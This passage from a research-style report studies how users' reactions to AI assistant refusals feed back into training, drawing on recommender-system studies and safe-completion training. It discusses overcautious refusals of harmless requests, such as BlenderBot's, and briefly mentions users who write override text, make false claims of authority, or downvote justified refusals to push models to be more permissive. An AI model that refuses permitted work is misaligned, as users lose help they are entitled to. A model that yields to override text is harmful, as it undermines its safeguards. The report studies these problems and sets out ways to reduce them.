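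Researchers who study refusals will need a comparison like the one Krauth and colleagues added. If an assistant refuses more with each version, users' reactions may not be the cause. BlenderBot became overcautious because its developers used a stock reply too often in training, and a developer could repeat that mistake in each version.

### Correcting for what the system chose to show

Krauth and colleagues also proposed a correction, which gives each rating more weight the less likely the recommender was to show that item. Suppose it shows someone a comedy 80% of the time and a documentary 20% of the time. Dividing each rating by its probability gives comedies a weight of 1.25 and documentaries a weight of 5. Over 100 recommendations, the roughly 80 comedies and 20 documentaries then each have a total weight of about 100, so the recommender learns as if it had shown both equally often.

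Simple weighting fails when an item has no chance of appearing, for example because the system never recommends the same film twice. The researchers' method fills such gaps with ratings from other times when the item could have appeared. In a simulated benchmark, it reduced the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82, while an earlier correction reduced it to 1.90.

The same idea might help a developer whose assistant sometimes answers a request and sometimes refuses it. If the assistant always refuses, its logs contain no answers that could be given more weight. The developer could use logs from an earlier, more permissive version instead, but only if users would still react to the answers the same way.

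That condition is a serious limitation because the method assumes that earlier recommendations don't change how a user reacts to later ones, whereas the proposed loop begins with refusals that make users more hostile. Although the method corrects for reactions that are missing because users never had the chance to react, it doesn't correct for reactions that the system provoked.

### When interests drift to extremes

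Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, dropped the assumption that users' tastes are fixed. In their main example, a user's interest in an item rises after a click and falls when the user ignores it. A small initial preference can then grow without limit, and they proved that it does so under fairly mild conditions if the system keeps showing the same item. The simplest version of their model has the same form as the two-line model of refusals and hostility, and also settles only if the gain is between −1 and 1.

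They then simulated one user, 100 items and five recommenders that each showed five items at a time. With every recommender except the random one, both the user's strongest interests and the recommendations quickly narrowed to about five items. Interests also drifted with the random recommender, but much more slowly.

Adding randomness didn't always slow the drift in users' interests. When the recommender had exact information about those interests, a little randomness sped up the drift because it helped the system find items whose appeal grew quickly. Larger amounts slowed it. The best remedies were continuous random exploration and a steady supply of new items, which lets the system limit how often it shows any one of them.

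Jiang and colleagues assumed that interests reinforce themselves, so their simulation can't show how common such drift is among real people. This assumption, like the drifting tastes that Wei and colleagues modelled, fits a growing liking for flattery better than it fits anger at refusals.

### Judging a new system on an old one's data

Companies often test a new recommender on records of how people used the old one. Those records mostly cover items the old system recommended, so the test favours new systems that make similar recommendations.

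*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) describes how this can reverse a comparison. In Simpson's paradox, a pattern within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In the paper's medical example, treatment A for kidney stones succeeded more often than treatment B with both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Treatment B had the better overall rate (83% against 78%) because doctors had mostly used it on small stones, which were easier to treat.

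The researchers found a similar problem when they compared two recommendation methods, BPR and WMF, on film ratings. Higher scores are better.

| Films in the test | Share of ratings | BPR | WMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,449 | 100% | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| All but the four most-rated | 99% | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| The four most-rated | 1% | 0.695 | 0.418 |

BPR won overall because it did so well on four films, so the important question is how much influence those films should have. Each method won in one of the groups, so this isn't strictly Simpson's paradox.

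A better test is to have people rate items chosen at random. Jadidinejad and colleagues had both random and ordinary ratings for music. BPR scored slightly higher than another method on the ordinary ratings (0.270 to 0.266) but slightly lower on the random ones (0.169 to 0.172). Across 104 models, the two tests' rankings also differed, with a correlation of 0.62. Scoring heavily exposed songs separately from the rest, then weighting the two groups by their share of the ratings, raised the correlation to 0.71. On a smaller set of coat ratings, the same adjustment raised it from 0.20 to 0.28.

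A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead the developer of an assistant. Suppose model A is good at calming people down and scores 8 in angry conversations and 6 in calm ones. Model B gives better answers from the start and scores 6 and 7. If half of the old, strict assistant's conversations on a topic are angry, A averages 7 when tested on them and B averages 6.5. But if B's better answers would leave only 10% of conversations angry, B would average 6.9 with its own users. A developer who relied on the old logs would choose the model that copes better with anger the old assistant caused.

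### Users who try to steer the system

People also change their behaviour because they know a system is learning from it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built, and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. They told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. Everyone actually heard randomly chosen songs.

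The first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the second group. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also rated more songs and skipped faster than those who didn't. They clicked more on controls that the instructions never mentioned, so they weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't get too much of the same.

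A like therefore partly reflects what the user expects the system to do with it. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 of 100 surveyed users said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. One wanted to help users in need reach more people. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research in which TikTok users changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to resist the suppression of marginalised groups.

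None of these studies covers chatbots, but users of an assistant could have the same motives. Someone who knows that companies train on ratings might give a justified refusal a thumbs-down, hoping the next model will be more permissive. Users who write override text are also being strategic, but they want to change the current reply. Neither tactic requires anger, so a company that filtered out insults would miss both.

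### How far the comparison carries over

Biased exposure carries over most directly to AI assistants, since both kinds of system collect reactions only to what they did. Both also lose the reactions of people who leave. The simulations offer little evidence about this loss. Chaney and colleagues had every user choose something at every step, so nobody could give up on a bad recommender.

A major difference is that chat users write their own requests. A video app's developer may never learn that users are interested in something the app doesn't show, but a strict assistant's logs still record the requests it refused. Its developer can therefore look for false refusals without relying on an experiment that happens to reveal them, at least until users stop asking. But chat logs can also contain insults and false claims of authority, which a record of skipped videos can't, so a model that learns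 from chat logs can be misled in more ways.

Assistant developers also add far more evidence from outside the loop than recommender developers do. At Meta, annotators marked false refusals by the character chatbot whether or not the user had complained, a check that a recommender learning mainly from clicks lacks.

Safety rules are a more fundamental difference. A recommender's owner will usually count it as an improvement if the system moves closer to what its users want. In an assistant, the same change can be a failure, because a justified refusal deliberately goes against what the user wants. The rules also restrict the remedy that worked best in the simulations, because a developer can't answer randomly chosen requests for help with a weapon to see how people react.

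Finally, the loop in the sleep-reminder experiment depended on what the recommender learned about each user. The experiment compared the feeds of two groups on the same platform, so it could detect that learning but not a change that reached everyone. An assistant's users generally share the next model. If their reactions to refusals changed that model, people who had used a strict version and people who had used a permissive one would both get the changed model, and comparing the two groups would show no difference.

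## How could developers detect the loop and weaken it?

A company could test the whole loop by giving two random groups of users different styles of refusal, training a model on each group's conversations, and comparing how readily the two models refuse. No published study has done this. Simpler tests can check individual links in the loop. Developers can weaken the loop by refusing less bluntly, cleaning their logs, and limiting how much users' reactions count in training.

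### A test of the whole chain

A developer could give half its users flat refusals and the other half refusals that explain the reason and offer safe help. Both versions would withhold the same dangerous information. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a steering method with roughly this aim, which makes refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

The developer would assign people to a style, not single conversations, because someone may carry a habit from one conversation to the next. Over about eight weeks, and then in training, it could answer four questions:

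1. Do refusals provoke people? The two groups have had the same experience until their first refusal, so any difference in the very next message comes from the style of refusal or from chance.
2. Do people form habits? The developer counts override text and false credentials at the start of later conversations, and how many people in each group stop using the assistant. It then gives everyone the same style and watches how long any difference lasts.
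3. Does the difference reach the training data? The developer runs both sets of logs through its usual filters and compares what is left.
4. Does it change the next model? The developer trains one model on each set of logs, from the same starting point and with the same recipe. It then tests both on the same held-out prompts, which neither saw in training. These should include harmless requests that sound risky, harmful requests, and both kinds after an insult.

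The last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of users' reactions, because the logs also contain the old assistant's replies. A model that imitates those replies will pick up its predecessor's style even if no user ever reacted to it. The developer therefore needs a second pair of models, trained on the same conversations with the ratings and the messages that followed refusals removed. If the models trained on full logs differ by 3 percentage points in their rate of false refusals, and the models trained without reactions differ by 2, users' reactions account for roughly 1 point.

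Chance differences between training runs could easily be that large. Training one model per group gives a sample of one for each group, no matter how many users supplied the logs. The developer could split each group into four and train a model on each part, but including the second set of models, this would take 16 training runs. That is affordable for a small model, or for a short final stage of training on top of a shared model, but hardly for a flagship model.

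Measuring the loop gain would require groups whose assistants refuse at different rates, which a trial of two styles doesn't provide. A developer that has found a way to reduce false refusals could release it to half its users first. If the old version wrongly refuses 15% of a set of harmless requests, the improved one refuses 10%, and users' reactions make their successors differ by 1 percentage point in the same direction, the gain is 1/5, or 0.2.

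### How large, and how fair to users

The trial would need many users. At the rate in the 2023 logs, a flagged message would come right after about 3.2% of refusals. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of a quarter, to 2.4%, the developer would need about 6,700 refusals in each group. Insults, threats and profanity alone follow only about 0.26% of refusals, so detecting the same proportional drop would take about 84,000 refusals per group, or 2.8 million replies if 3% of replies are refusals. Both sample sizes assume that refusals are independent, but one person can receive several, so the developer would need to count only each person's first refusal or collect more data. Meta's experiment with hearts covered at least a million prompts per version, so a large company could run a trial of this size, but a university could not.

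The main ethical problem is that, for weeks, one group gets replies that the developer expects to annoy them. Some users of chatbots for mental health support felt betrayed or patronised by refusals, so the trial should exclude conversations about self-harm and similar crises, and the developer should stop early if one group is clearly worse off. Informed consent is difficult because people behave differently when they know what a system is learning from them. As a compromise, the developer could give users a general notice beforehand and a full explanation afterwards. The developer is also limited to logs from people who allow training, and they may not react like everyone else.

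### What smaller tests can show

Developers could find out whether refusal wording affects the user's next message by running an ordinary A/B test, with no training afterwards. Zeng and colleagues call for such a test of apologies because their logs can't establish that apologies cause hostility. Developers could also compare two kinds of refusal that Li and colleagues distinguish by whether they put responsibility on the company, by citing the assistant's own rules, or on the user, by calling the request harmful. Li and colleagues suggest that this choice may affect whether people revise the request, lose trust or simply rephrase, though they didn't test it on users.

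A developer can also study training without involving users. It could train two reward models on existing logs, one with users' reactions to refusals and one without, and compare how they score good refusals. This would show how much those reactions affect the scores, as the corrected ratings in WildReward did, but not whether the old assistant's refusals had provoked the reactions.

A change in the logs alone is much weaker evidence of a loop. Researchers call a change in incoming data "concept drift", and ordinary drift detectors can't identify its cause. A rise in override text could follow a stricter refusal policy, a viral post or the start of the school year. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for drift that the model causes.

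The CheckerBoard method replaces the model's decisions with a fixed pattern and repeatedly reverses it. For example, a lender might approve every small loan and reject every large one for 1,000 applications, then do the opposite for the next 1,000. If approvals attract similar applicants, applications for small loans should become more common while the lender is approving them, and applications for large loans should become more common after it switches. The method compares applications at the start and end of each period and tests whether the changes follow the pattern. This helps distinguish a feedback loop from a general rise in applications, which wouldn't reverse each time the lender switched.

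Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. In simulations where cases became rarer after the decision that triggered the loop, the method detected a weak effect in half the runs and an effect ten times stronger in all of them. It also raised a false alarm in 10% of runs with no effect, and in up to 20% in other experiments. The researchers call these false alarm rates low, but their statistical threshold was 1%.

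Three of their other findings matter for assistants:

- A standard detector that watches for rising errors missed every model-caused shift, because the feedback didn't make the model's errors more frequent. A company that monitors only complaints could likewise miss a loop in which annoyed users leave.
- Once a loop has settled, the data stop changing and there is nothing left to detect. A company that has refused the same requests for years might see no drift even if its refusals had shaped its users' behaviour long ago.
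- The method failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. Insults, threats and profanity made up about 0.13% of messages in the 2023 logs.

CheckerBoard also requires deliberately wrong decisions, which for an assistant would mean refusing harmless requests or answering dangerous ones. A developer could instead alternate the style of refusal, for example by giving flat refusals about medicines and explained refusals about computer security for two weeks, then swapping them. If users were more hostile about whichever topic got flat refusals, the style would probably be the cause. Each period needs to be long enough for habits to form, but longer periods make it more likely that outside events will affect the results.

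### Safer answers instead of flat refusals

The most direct way to weaken the loop is to give users less to be angry about. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable, then answer in full or refuse. When the researchers asked one of these models, o3, for technical details about igniting fireworks, it answered a neutrally worded request in full but refused a more suspicious wording of the same request with a single sentence.

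Safe-completion training judges the reply instead of the request. The model first learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without usable details, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one model scores each reply's helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety, s, on the same scale. The reward is

r = h × s

A reply can be rated helpful for doing what the user asked or for refusing with a good explanation and useful alternatives. These invented scores for one borderline request show the effect.

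| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer that clearly breaks the rules | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| General answer without the risky details | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, which differ in many other ways too. Human reviewers judged replies to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, some of them harmless, without knowing which model wrote each reply.

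| Comparison | Training | Replies judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Matched models | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe-completion (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

The matched comparison is good evidence that the training made replies more helpful without making them less safe overall. But by OpenAI's automatic grading, the matched safe-completion model broke the rules slightly more often on clearly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly less serious.

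The evaluation didn't measure how users reacted. The reviewers hadn't asked the questions themselves, and nobody recorded follow-up messages. The training probably reduces annoyance, since people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred partial answers to refusals. Vague answers may still irritate regular users, though GPT-5's reply about the fireworks avoids this by first declining to give the details and then offering alternatives.

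### Cleaning the logs

Deduplication takes little compute and removes much of the override text, but it also removes repeated harmless messages. If 1,000 people separately type "that's not what I asked" after the same false refusal, only one complaint remains. A developer could avoid this by removing only duplicates of long texts, which few people would write independently.

Deleting hostile messages is a much worse option. Assuming the accuracy that Zeng and colleagues measured holds for the 2023 logs, a developer who deleted everything the lexicon flagged would remove about 92% of the mistreatment that either the lexicon or the moderation classifier found, along with some 19,000 messages that weren't mistreatment. Deleting only the messages that both flagged would keep most of those 19,000, but would remove just 8% of the mistreatment.

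Even a filter that identified hostile conversations perfectly would remove useful data. Some of these conversations contain fair complaints about false refusals, which show the developer its mistakes. The filter would also discard many complaints about wrong answers and ignored instructions, and leave fewer conversations with angry people for training the next model.

Zeng and colleagues suggest removing duplicates and then screening opening messages as an efficient way to clean training data. This would also leave in insults that follow a refusal, some of which are complaints worth keeping.

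Limiting each user's weight stops a few people from dominating the data. If ten people send 200 ratings each and 990 people send two each, the ten supply about half of all the ratings. Counting at most five ratings per person cuts their share to about 2.5%. But heavy users may also be the ones who know a subject best. If the ten are pharmacists whom the assistant keeps refusing, the limit discards most of the evidence about questions on medicines. The limit also doesn't reduce the influence of a prompt that thousands of people copy. Both this limit and filtering out suspected trolls by their record require the company to link conversations to accounts.

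A more thorough remedy is to keep users' requests but have trained raters judge new replies to them, as Meta did with its character chatbot. The developer could show raters only the conversation up to the first refusal, so that the user's mood afterwards doesn't influence their judgement. It would also need separate ratings for replies to users who are already angry, so that the next model is still trained to respond to them.

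This costs time and money. Yuan and colleagues used three to five reviewers per comparison, and at that rate 2,000 prompts take 6,000 to 10,000 judgements for each pair of models. Those reviewers didn't see OpenAI's rules. That suited a test of public opinion, but raters looking for false refusals would need to see the rules, because whether a refusal is false depends on them. Raters also can't always tell what a user needed or whether the advice worked.

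### Keeping user signals in their place

A developer that still wants to learn from thumbs-ups can keep them from outweighing safety by multiplying the scores for predicted user approval and safety instead of adding them. OpenAI does this with helpfulness and safety. Suppose a harmful answer scores 0.9 for approval and 0 for safety, and a justified refusal scores 0.1 and 1. If the developer adds the scores with weights of 0.6 on approval and 0.4 on safety, the harmful answer gets 0.54 and the refusal 0.46, so training favours the harmful answer. If the developer multiplies them, the harmful answer gets 0 and the refusal 0.1, so training favours the refusal.

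Multiplying by the safety score works only if that score is accurate. If the safety model mistakenly gives the harmful answer 0.2, that answer's reward is 0.18, which is again the highest. OpenAI's version is better protected because its helpfulness score can reward a well-explained refusal, whereas users' ratings seldom do. The safety score also has to cover the same conversations as the user signal, which it didn't in Meta's experiment with hearts.

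A company can reduce the weight of user signals further, as Meta did with its character chatbot, but it then learns more slowly from them that its assistant is refusing harmless requests. It needs another way to find these false refusals, which means paying raters again.

### Limits on abusing the assistant

In August 2025, Anthropic also let two models end conversations in its consumer chat apps in rare cases of persistent harm or abuse, mainly for the models' sake. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes this as part of the company's exploratory work on AI welfare. Anthropic was highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, but in case they do, it saw letting them leave potentially distressing conversations as a precaution with little downside. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the models were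 to end a conversation only after several refusals and attempts to redirect the user had failed, and not if someone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others.

Anthropic went further in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), announced on 8 October and in effect since 12 November. The update bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the ban covers only extreme cases with no discernible purpose, and exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and testing. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, notes that Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by ending the conversation, and that the rule doesn't explicitly mention banning users.

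Critics reply that the rule treats software as a person, encourages unhealthy attachment to it and restricts what customers may do with a product they pay for, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, rejects the idea that AI could be conscious. If he is right, there is no case for the precaution. The exemptions weaken the objection about customers, since few people have a use for purposeless cruelty. But Goa reports that Anthropic has published no figures on how often its models end conversations, so outsiders can't check how rare this is.

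Anthropic's stated reasons don't include protecting its training data. A Slashdot commenter suspected they should, because a model trained on cruel messages might become cruel. Masking users' words in training largely prevents that. Another commenter pointed out that constant undeserved praise could do as much damage.

The rule could still affect the logs, though this is an inference and nobody has measured it. Most angry reactions to refusals should stay in the data because the rule exempts frustration and pushback. The conversations that end early would be the long ones with repeated refusals, where any effect of refusals on hostility should be easiest to see. The logs would lack the insults that would have come later in those conversations, so measured hostility could fall even if the refusals hadn't improved. Some users might also see the ending as another refusal and start their next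 conversation angrier. A developer running the randomised trial should therefore count every ended conversation as an outcome. Otherwise, the version that led more users to become abusive might appear to have calmer users.

Banning accounts would change which users appear in the logs. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Those bans were for other violations, since they came before the cruelty rule. If the company also banned people for cruelty, later logs would contain less abuse simply because those users were gone, even if refusals provoked the remaining users as much as before.
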